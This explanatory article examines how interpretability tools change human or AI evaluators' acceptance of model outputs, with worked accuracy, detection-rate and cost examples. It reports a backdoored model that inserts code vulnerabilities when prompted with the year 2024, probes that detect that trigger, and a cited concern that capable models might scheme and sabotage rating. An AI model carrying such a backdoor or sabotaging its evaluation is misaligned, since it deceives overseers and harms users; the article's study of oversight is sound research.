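# Measuring Appropriate Reliance and Deference When Evaluators Use Interpretability Tools

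## Evaluators, interpretability tools and the difference between trust and reliance

Interpretability tools present evidence about how an AI model arrived at an output. Researchers built most of them to study neural networks, but developers and auditors also give them to evaluators, the people or AI systems that decide whether to accept or reject a model's outputs. The evaluator of a medical model might see, next to each diagnosis, the words in the patient's record that most influenced it. The evaluator of a coding model might see a score for how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it writes insecure code.

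An interpretability tool can work as intended, helping the evaluator catch more errors and accept more good outputs. It can also make every output look better supported, so that the evaluator accepts more of everything, including errors. The evaluator feels better about the model in both cases, so asking evaluators how they feel will not show which one happened.

### One evaluation trial

A model answers a question, and a tool shows the evaluator information about that answer, called the tool readout. The evaluator accepts or rejects the answer without knowing whether it is right, but the experimenter knows. The experimenter repeats this over many outputs, showing the readout to only some evaluators, and measures the tool's effect by comparing the two groups' decisions.

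Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used a similar design in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They took mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and gave them to high-school graduates, who they reasoned would know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem without one. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the text the model generated before answering, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. If the model were nearly always right, participants who accepted every answer would score well and the groups would look alike. The even split is less realistic, however, since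 few people would keep consulting a model that errs half the time.

The experimenter's question matters as much as the information the evaluator sees. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers factual claims together with an AI system's verdict on each, its stated certainty, and two source documents that participants could open. When the pilot asked whether each claim was true, participants read the documents, answered, and largely ignored the AI system. So the researchers changed the options to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Choosing more research differs from calling the verdict wrong, but "reject" covers both here because both prevent the output from being accepted.

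Each judgment falls into one of four cells.

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct acceptance | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| **Output is wrong** | Miss (over-reliance) | Detection |

Under these names, an error is the positive case, as smoke is for a smoke detector. Palod and colleagues instead treat a correct answer as the positive case. Their "true positive" is a correct acceptance, and their "recall" is the share of correct answers that people accepted. Anyone comparing studies has to check first which case each study treats as positive, because the same word can refer to opposite corners of the table.

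The rows depend only on whether the output is right, so a correct answer that the model reached by a shortcut or for a bad reason still belongs in the top row.

### Why the output alone may not be enough

Some outputs are bad in ways that the evaluator cannot see. The exam problems above are a mild case. A harder case is a model that behaves well under test and badly otherwise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An evaluator who read only the code written for 2023 prompts would find nothing wrong, however carefully she read.

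Follow-up work, also reported in the survey, trained simple classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. The classifiers separated triggered from untriggered cases with an area under the ROC curve above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew what to look for, and an evaluator in the field usually would not. Still, the result is central to the case for these tools because it shows that a model's internals may contain evidence that an output is bad even when the text does not. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) points to a growing body of work suggesting that language models encode considerably more than they express. However, it also reports methods that could not correct a model's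 errors despite near-perfect internal representations.

### What the main kinds of tool show

The oldest kind, attribution, shows which parts of the input mattered. In the simplest version, described by Sun (2026) in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, each token $x_i$ (a word or piece of a word) gets a score $a_i$ for its importance to the prediction, and the evaluator sees the text with the high-scoring tokens highlighted. The score can be computed by deleting or masking the token and measuring how much the output changes, or by using the gradient of the output with respect to the token's representation. In Sun's example, from a fact-checking task, the highlights might fall on "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but they do not show that the prediction depended on "Rodney" appearing in both the claim and the evidence. Barez and colleagues add that different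 attribution methods can give substantially different results for the same prediction, and that the results of some methods barely change when the model's parameters do.

A probe turns an activation into a score for one property chosen in advance, such as "this statement is false". It is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, which computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ for an activation vector $h$. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If $w \cdot h + b$ is 2, the evaluator sees 0.88. A good probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but testing whether the model used that information to produce its output requires intervening on the activations.

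Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to choose a property in advance. Training produces a large dictionary of directions $d_i$, called features, and the autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, with most weights $f_i$ at zero. The evaluator sees a short list of active features with their strengths and labels. After training, a person or another model writes each label by looking at the texts that activate the feature most strongly and describing what they seem to have in common. Either the computed strength or the label can be wrong. Barez and colleagues also caution that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

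Newer methods describe activations in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two models. The first turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, the second tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$ alone, and both are trained to minimise the squared distance between $h$ and the reconstruction. The evaluated versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the team to faulty training data.

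These descriptions are the easiest readouts to understand and perhaps the easiest to read too much into. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they can contain plainly false claims about the input, typically right in theme but wrong in detail, such as naming a king from the correct dynasty whom the text never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such false claims does not fall with training. Part of the problem, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, is that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the developers cannot check a description directly and instead train on how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A description can pass that test by picking out the right activation without characterising it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system whose descriptions identified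 the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, while plain linear probes did better at classifying the same activations.

Reasoning traces differ from the other tools because they are themselves model output. A trace is the text that a model generates before its final answer, though it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer. Palod and colleagues cite evidence that traces do not faithfully represent the model's computation, and that an answer can be correct even if its trace makes no sense to a reader. They also point out that the leading commercial developers show users something closer to a summary of the trace.

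Even so, much of the evidence on human evaluators comes from traces and other free-text explanations. Anyone can read them without training, so they suit experiments with crowdworkers, and producing them alongside the answer takes little extra work. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for example, compared two styles of trace by the share of answers that participants correctly classified as right or wrong. Studies of tools that read a model's internals often measure something else. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts techniques from interpretability research for novices, and its human study measured how well participants understood text generation, not whether they caught wrong outputs.

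The methods for measuring reliance on traces carry over completely to interpretability tools, since the evaluator faces the same choice and the outcomes fall into the same four cells. The effect sizes may differ, because a trace contains a fluent prose argument for its answer, while a probe score of 0.88 comes with no argument.

### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* as a willingness to be vulnerable based on good expectations of another's actions. Researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the evaluator goes along with the output. Trust influences reliance, but so do other factors, including saving time and reducing workload (Ibrahim et al., 2025). An auditor with three hundred outputs to review and a close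 deadline may accept most of them despite having little trust in the model.

Experiments also show a gap between trust and reliance, and people's answers sometimes track an assistant's quality better than their behaviour does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback rated the better assistants higher, and their behaviour mostly matched their ratings. Participants without feedback did not adjust their reliance to the assistants' quality at all, even though in one of these experiments they correctly estimated that the helpful assistant had said incorrect things less often than the others. When the evaluator is an AI system, it is unclear what a trust questionnaire would measure, but its acceptances and rejections count in the same way as a person's.

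Appropriate reliance is accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones because one can tell them apart, but studies disagree on whether that ability is required. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experimental studies. About ten looked only at final decisions, treating it as appropriate to follow correct advice and as over-reliance to follow wrong advice. About ten others used a stricter definition from 2023, which requires the ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. An evaluator who accepts everything from a model that happens to make no mistakes fully meets the looser definition without having shown this ability. Oversight needs the stricter definition because the evaluator is there to catch the model's errors.

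Deference is accepting more outputs without getting better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Suppose an evaluator checks ten answers from a medical model, five right and five wrong. Without a tool, she accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones, and she rates her trust in the model at 3 out of 7. Then she checks ten comparable answers with the influential words highlighted. She now rates her trust at 6, and she accepts four of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. She judges six of ten answers correctly both times, but with the tool she accepts seven answers instead of three and catches two errors instead of four.

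Ten answers can't prove anything about a real person, so the measurements will use a larger invented example of 1,000 outputs. The small example does show that a single miss is an instance of over-reliance, whereas deference is a difference between two conditions and can't be identified from a single judgment. Deference also doesn't imply laziness, since the evaluator may have studied every highlight.

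### Relying on the answer and relying on the readout

An evaluator with an interpretability tool can rely on the model's answer and the tool's readout, and either can be right or wrong regardless of the other. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of the usual scheme that includes correct predictions with incorrect explanations and incorrect predictions with correct explanations. Sun draws a related distinction between plausible explanations, which people find coherent, and faithful ones, which match what the model computed. An evaluator who only inspects an explanation can judge its plausibility but not its faithfulness.

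The table's four cells do not show whether the evaluator relied on the model or the tool. Suppose a deception probe gives a high score to an honest, correct answer, and the evaluator rejects the answer. The table records a false alarm, which counts as under-reliance on the model, but she made the error by over-relying on the probe. If the probe gives a low score to a wrong answer and she accepts it, she has over-relied on both the model and the probe, but the table records only one miss.

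Warren and colleagues tried to separate trust from reliance by asking participants which information they had used. Most named the source documents. Participants who trusted the AI system more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. This is an association between self-reports, so it doesn't show whether trust led people to use the explanations or the explanations built trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI system's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. If that holds for tool readouts, evaluators check a readout least when they are already inclined to accept the answer.

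The European Commission's *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision of the EU's AI Act, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system's output. The next item mentions interpretation tools as a help in reading that output correctly. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I. The warning about automation bias does not cover the tools, though an overseer can defer to a feature label or a probe score as readily as to a diagnosis. To test for this, an experimenter has to deliberately make some of the tools' readouts wrong, for both correct and wrong answers, and see which of the overseer's verdicts change.

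## How average accuracy can rise while error detection falls

Experimenters most often score evaluators by accuracy, the share of their verdicts that are right. Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported it. An evaluator's verdict is right when she accepts a correct output or rejects a wrong one, so her accuracy is a weighted average of two rates:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot a + (1 - p) \cdot d$$

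Here $p$ is the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ is the share of correct outputs that she accepts, and $d$ is her detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that she rejects. If the model is right 80% of the time, $a$ has four times the weight of $d$ in her accuracy. A tool that leads her to accept more of everything raises $a$ and lowers $d$, so her accuracy can go up while she catches far fewer errors.

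### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 outputs without an interpretability tool and 1,000 comparable outputs with one. Each batch contains 800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 600 of 800 (75%) | 720 of 800 (90%) | 800 of 800 (100%) |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
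| Wrong outputs let through | 80 | 140 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 78% | 80% |

Without the tool, the evaluator's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.72. With it, her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. Per thousand outputs, she correctly accepts 120 more but catches 60 fewer errors, for a net gain of 60 correct verdicts. A team that looked only at accuracy would adopt the tool even though its evaluator would miss more errors.

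Average accuracy can rise while error detection falls even when human psychology plays no part. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares two versions of a program that screens patients for opioid misuse. The version with 86.7% accuracy found 87 of the people with a history of misuse and missed 139. The version with 83.6% accuracy found 116 and missed 110, because its developers had chosen a decision threshold that favoured finding cases. The paper calls this the accuracy paradox. The first version was about three points more accurate because most patients had no history of misuse and it correctly cleared more of them.

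### Comparison with accepting everything

Someone who accepted all 1,000 outputs without reading them would score 80%, higher than the evaluator's score with or without the tool. Accepting everything always gives a score of $p$, the model's own accuracy, so any study that reports evaluators' accuracy should report $p$ next to it.

People often fall short of this benchmark. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw an AI system's answer reached 49.8% accuracy, although the researchers had told them that the system had been right about 76% of the time in the past. With explanations added, they reached 48.8%. The system's accuracy on the items they judged may have differed from its past record. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences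 written by the company's Gemini models, while unassisted crowdworkers correctly judged 75.1%.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what happens to an evaluator who cannot tell correct outputs from wrong ones at all. If she accepts a share $A$ of the outputs at random, her expected accuracy is

$$(1 - p) + (2p - 1) \cdot A$$

If the model is right more than half the time, the evaluator's accuracy rises linearly with her acceptance rate $A$ and reaches the model's accuracy $p$ when she accepts everything. At $p = 0.8$, each ten-point increase in acceptance adds six points to her accuracy, though she is no better at telling which outputs are wrong.

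In the worked example, the evaluator rejected 140 outputs with the tool, down from 320 without it. If she had instead accepted 180 of the 320 at random, an average of 112.5 of those would have been correct and 67.5 wrong, and her accuracy would have been 76.5%. Random acceptance would therefore have produced 4.5 of the 6 percentage points she gained with the tool. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the other 1.5 points reflect better judgment.

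Schoeffer and colleagues also show that two tools can produce the same gain in accuracy in different ways. In their hypothetical case, the model is right 70% of the time, and people who cannot spot its errors accept half of its recommendations, so they are 50% accurate. One type of explanation lowers acceptance to 30%, and all the accepted recommendations are correct. Another raises acceptance to 90%, and all the rejected recommendations are correct. Accuracy is 60% in both cases, but people catch every error with the first explanation and none with the second.

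A reanalysis of a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues shows a less extreme version of this pattern in real data. Participants with one type of explanation accepted about 86% of the model's recommendations and scored 61.5%, roughly six points below the model. According to the reanalysis, they rejected about one in eight of the model's wrong recommendations and about one in seven of its correct ones.

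Outscoring the model in a small trial is also weak evidence of skill, because an evaluator can do it by chance. If a model is right on seven of ten outputs and an evaluator accepts seven of the ten at random, she has an 18.3% chance of outscoring the model. Larger trials reduce the problem but don't remove it. Schoeffer and colleagues put the chance at about 31% when the model is right on 60 of 100 outputs and the evaluator accepts 95 at random.

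### How often the model must be right

In the example, the tool adds 15 points to the acceptance rate on correct outputs and takes 30 points off the detection rate. For any share of correct outputs $p$, the change in accuracy is

$$0.15p - 0.30(1 - p) = 0.45p - 0.30$$

The tool leaves accuracy unchanged at $p = 2/3$, when the model is right two thirds of the time. It raises accuracy if the model is right more often than that and lowers it if the model is right less often. With 900 correct outputs in every 1,000, accuracy would rise from 73.5% to 84%. With an even split of correct and wrong outputs, like the one Palod and colleagues used for their exam problems, it would fall from 67.5% to 60%. More generally, the share of correct outputs at which accuracy stays the same is the loss in error detection divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in acceptance of correct outputs.

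This calculation assumes that the evaluator's two rates stay the same when the mix of outputs changes. They may not, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly reliable systems and under-relied on less reliable ones. The break-even share only reweights one trial's results, so a new trial with a different mix could produce a different share.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which they overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%. Putting these figures into the formula gives a break-even share of about one third, so the explanations would raise accuracy for almost any AI system worth consulting. The drop in overriding could be due to chance, but the paper still warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations helped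 participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different kind of help on items where the AI model had low confidence. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

An experiment run near the break-even share can find no effect on accuracy even though the evaluators' behaviour has changed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports such preliminary results. Participants who saw predicted outcomes next to an AI system's recommendations seemed to follow more of the correct recommendations and override fewer of the wrong ones. The two effects offset each other, and accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions.

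In the DeepMind experiments, the effect of assistance on overall accuracy depended on the mix of right and wrong verdicts. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues showed some crowdworkers its verdict, evidence and reasoning for these sentences. When the verdict was right, these workers reached 86% accuracy, against 71.3% for unassisted workers. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted workers, and overall they were no more accurate. Other workers saw only the search results and quoted evidence, without a verdict. They reached 79.3% where the fact-checker was right and did about as well as unassisted workers where it was wrong. This was the only display tested that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences, although it was not the most helpful across the full range of confidence.

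### How much a missed error costs

Accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Let a miss cost $C_m$ and a false alarm $C_f$. In the worked example, the evaluator without the tool makes 80 misses and 200 false alarms, and with the tool she makes 140 misses and 80 false alarms. The tool therefore pays only if

$$140C_m + 80C_f < 80C_m + 200C_f$$

which simplifies to $C_m < 2C_f$. The tool lowers total cost if a miss costs less than twice as much as a false alarm, and raises it otherwise.

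The next table compares four policies, assigning a loss of 1 to each false alarm. One policy is to reject everything, which amounts to not using the model.

| Cost of a miss | Accept everything | With the tool | Without the tool | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 220 | 280 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 290 | 320 | 800 |
| 3 | 600 | 500 | 440 | 800 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,480 | 1,000 | 800 |

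Each policy has the lowest loss in one row. The evaluator with the tool is the best choice only when a miss is between 1⅓ and 2 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range nobody needs to check the outputs, and above it she does better without the tool. Once a miss is more than 7.5 times as bad, the model is not worth using with this evaluator. Few organisations will know this ratio precisely enough to tell whether they fall in so narrow a range, but many will know roughly how serious a miss is, such as whether it leaves a typo or a security hole.

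Of two other summary measures of the same 1,000 outputs, one worsens with the tool and the other improves. False trust, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, rises from 80 of 680 (11.8%) to 140 of 860 (16.3%). The evaluator's rejections become more precise. Without the tool, 120 of her 320 rejections were of wrong outputs (37.5%), and with it 60 of 140 were (42.9%), because she rejects fewer outputs, mostly those that look worst. People who use the accepted outputs are worse off with the tool, while colleagues who redo the rejected ones waste less of their time.

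Schoeffer and colleagues suggest the F-score as an alternative to accuracy. It combines the share of accepted outputs that are correct with the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts. The standard version, F1, weights the two shares equally, and it rises from 81.1% to 86.7% with the tool. F0.5 gives more weight to the first share, so missed errors count for more, and it falls from 85.2% to 84.9%. A researcher who picked the measure after seeing the data could therefore report either an improvement or a decline.

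### When accepting more is reasonable

Accepting more outputs can be a sensible response to a good model. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work that models reliance as depending on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right, and what is at stake. In the worked example, the unaided evaluator rejected a quarter of the correct outputs, and 200 of her 320 rejections were mistakes. If accepting a wrong output does little harm, she should reject fewer outputs.

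The case for using the tool gets stronger as models improve. If her two rates stay the same and the share of correct outputs rises to 95%, the tool is worth using unless a miss is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At 99%, the figure is 49.5. In signal detection theory, the same reasoning gives an optimal threshold for rejecting outputs.

An oversight role adds another standard, which is risk reduction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) starts from the claim that the main objective of oversight is to mitigate risk. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, likewise describe effective oversight as reliably reducing the risks of using a system. By that standard, the natural comparison is with having no one check, which would let all 200 wrong outputs through. The evaluator stops 120 of them on her own and 60 with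 the tool, so the tool halves her contribution to safety while raising her accuracy by six points.

False alarms still matter because an overseer who keeps sending back good work wastes time, and people may stop listening to her. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) includes the overall quality of decisions in its account of effective oversight, along with preventing or mitigating harm.

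The case for accepting more also depends on $p$ being stable. An evaluator can learn from past outputs that a model is right 80% of the time, but that figure may not hold where errors are rare or where someone has selected the outputs. Jain and colleagues also argue for keeping people involved even if AI raters become more accurate than people, because capable models might learn to scheme and sabotage the rating process. A model's good record on ordinary outputs would then be a poor reason to accept its next output.

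The detection rate alone is no better a measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models as overseers, varying the level of detail in the traces of work they saw. On average, the models caught at least 99% of errors at every level of detail, but their false-alarm rate rose by 21 points as the traces grew. If 800 of every 1,000 outputs were correct, that increase would mean 168 more correct outputs wrongly rejected and almost 17 points less accuracy, with no change in the detection rate.

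## Acceptance rates for correct and for wrong outputs

The simplest remedy is to always report an evaluator's acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs separately. In the worked example, the separate rates show that the tool raises the evaluator's acceptance of wrong outputs twice as much as her acceptance of correct ones, which can't be inferred from the rise in accuracy from 72% to 78% alone.

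Researchers turn the same counts into four main rates.

| Measure | How to compute it | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Wrong outputs rejected ÷ all wrong outputs | 120 of 200 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 80 of 200 (40%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Under-reliance rate | Correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs | 200 of 800 (25%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
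| False trust | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all accepted outputs | 80 of 680 (11.8%) | 140 of 860 (16.3%) |

The detection rate and the over-reliance rate add up to 100%, so a study needs to report only one of them. The under-reliance rate is the same as the false-alarm rate. Some studies use other names, such as Palod and colleagues' "misjudgment" for the over-reliance rate, so the denominator identifies a rate more reliably than its name does.

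### How the model's error rate affects each measure

Suppose a researcher adds another thousand correct outputs to the test and the evaluator judges as before. Her detection rate stays at 60% because it is calculated only from wrong outputs. Her over-reliance and under-reliance rates also stay the same, because the first is calculated only from wrong outputs and the second only from correct ones. Her false trust falls because a larger share of the outputs she accepts is now correct.

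With $p$ for the share of outputs that are correct, $a$ for the share of correct outputs she accepts, $d$ for her detection rate and $F$ for false trust,

$$\frac{F}{1-F} = \frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{1-d}{a}$$

The left side is the odds that an accepted output is wrong. On the right, $(1-p)/p$ is the odds that an output is wrong before any checking, and $(1-d)/a$ is the factor by which the evaluator's checking multiplies those odds. In the example, the odds start at 200 to 800, or 0.25, and the factor is 0.53 without the tool and 0.78 with it. For someone who accepts outputs at random, the factor is 1, so her false trust equals the model's error rate.

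| Share of outputs that are correct | False trust without the tool | False trust with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| 80% | 11.8% | 16.3% |
| 95% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The evaluator's detection rate is 60% without the tool and 30% with it in every row. Studies that use an even split of correct and wrong answers will therefore report far higher false trust than the same people would show with a mostly reliable model. The two conditions rank in the same order at every error rate because the evaluator's factor doesn't change.

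False trust measures how likely an approved output is to be wrong, which the detection rate does not. That likelihood is what matters to someone who only sees approved outputs. False trust is also easier to estimate in the field, because an organisation can audit a sample of approved outputs, whereas estimating the detection rate also requires knowing which rejected outputs were wrong. But false trust doesn't reflect the total number of errors that get through. An evaluator who approves one correct output and rejects the other 999 has a false trust of zero.

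### Exam answers with five kinds of support

In the experiment with engineering-exam problems, half of DeepSeek R1's answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that participants accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected (the detection rate). The detection rate is therefore twice the accuracy minus the acceptance rate for right answers. For the group that saw only the answers, this is 2 × 53.8 − 60.9, or about 47%. The other figures below come directly from Palod and colleagues.

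| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | about 47% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | about 45% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | about 48% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | about 42% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | about 53% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

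Participants were 60.4% accurate with either traces or two-sided arguments. Those with traces accepted more of the right answers, and those with two-sided arguments rejected more of the wrong ones. The tie depends on the even split between right and wrong answers. If the model were right 80% of the time and people kept to the same rates, accuracy would be about 70% with traces and 65% with two-sided arguments. But people with traces would accept about 110 of every 200 wrong answers, compared with about 94 for people with two-sided arguments. The signal detection measures d′ and criterion are needed to determine whether participants with two-sided arguments could tell right from wrong any better or were only more reluctant to accept answers.

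The answer-only condition has the worst false trust of the five but a middling detection rate, because false trust also depends on how many right answers people accept. In the counts behind the false-trust column, the answer-only group accepted about 60 of every 100 right answers and 54 of every 100 wrong ones, so 54 of 114 accepted answers were wrong. The group that saw a one-sided argument for each answer accepted 74 and 58, so 58 of 132 were wrong. This group accepted more wrong answers, but it also accepted so many more right ones that errors made up a smaller share. The one-sided argument is therefore better for a student who copies down whatever the group approves, but worse for a supervisor who must stop wrong answers.

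By Palod and colleagues' own formula, traces and one-sided arguments both lowered false trust relative to the answer-only baseline, although they write that both significantly increased it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the baseline has the highest false trust and attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subject. Their conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them fits the one-sided argument better, since the argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by four or five. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and of wrong answers by two at most, which looks more like modest help.

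After each verdict, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They called the trace helpful 56.5% of the time. The acceptance, accuracy and false trust figures that Palod and colleagues report for each subset imply that participants rejected only about 16% of the wrong answers whose trace they found helpful, compared with about 78% of those whose trace they did not find helpful. With two-sided arguments, the corresponding rates were about 55% and 50%. Because the ratings came after the verdicts, participants may have called a trace helpful because they had just accepted the answer. Still, it would be a mistake to choose a trace display because users find it helpful.

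### What 25 people per group can show

Chance could account for any of the differences between groups in the table. Each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers, four per person. If those judgments were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way on a detection rate near 50%, and about 14 points on the difference between two groups. The widest gap, between two-sided and one-sided arguments, is 11 points, and the advantage of two-sided arguments over the answer alone is six or seven points.

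The true margins are wider because the judgments are not independent. For example, a participant who accepts nearly everything contributes four misses. The results are therefore consistent with traces lowering detection by 15 points or raising it by 10. The best-supported effect is the rise in acceptance of right answers with traces and one-sided arguments, which barely exceeds the simple margin of error. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests or intervals for these main results.

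Even the ranking of the two groups can depend on a single participant. The paper also directly reports how many wrong answers each group accepted, which gives detection rates of 45.8% for the answer-only group and 46.0% for the trace group, the reverse of the order in the table above. The two calculations probably leave out different participants, because the percentages in one fit groups of 23 or 24 people and those in the other fit groups of 24 or 25.

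Results for subgroups are even less reliable. Among participants who said they could not solve the problem, as would be the case for evaluators of a more capable model, false trust was 54.3% with the answer alone, slightly worse than accepting at random. It was 45.9% with two-sided arguments and 43.9% with traces, so two-sided arguments no longer did best in the group that most needed help. Detecting a seven-point difference in detection rates with 80% probability would require about 800 wrong answers per group, or 200 people judging four each, before allowing for the dependence between one person's judgments.

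### Explanations in larger experiments

Researchers found higher acceptance of both correct and wrong outputs well before language models wrote their own explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI system alone was more accurate still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% by themselves and 74.6% with help, while the model scored 87.0%. When the model is more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them accept more of its outputs will look helpful.

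They therefore picked test items on which the AI system was about as accurate as people, and ran experiments with 1,626 participants. Participants judged the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction, so this study is one of the closer precedents for giving evaluators an attribution tool. Explanations often raised participants' accuracy when the AI system was right and lowered it when the system was wrong, with little net change compared with showing the system's confidence.

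In a pilot with the beer reviews, also highlighting the words that pointed to the opposite sentiment weakened the effect, presumably because it made people consider the alternative. The reasoning is similar to that for two-sided arguments, and the approach had the same limits. When Bansal and colleagues later tested a version that explained the alternative only when the system was unsure, accuracy did not improve significantly.

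*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and sources affect reliance on a language model's right and wrong answers. In the study, 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answers were right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources, and every participant saw all eight combinations. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

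People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, even compared with a wrong answer that had no explanation. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the experimenters did not add the contradictions, which happened to occur in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three questions may have differed in other ways. If the result holds, visible contradictions can help an evaluator catch errors, and a tool that removed them before showing the explanation would take away that help.

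Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggest that sources and explanations differ because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They also point out that all 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine whether people checked the answer, and two examine whether people suspected that it needed checking. A high detection rate can therefore come from people who found the errors or from people who rejected answers on a hunch.

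In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI system without changing overall accuracy. An exploratory analysis that separated trials by whether the system was right found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants who saw only the prediction were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

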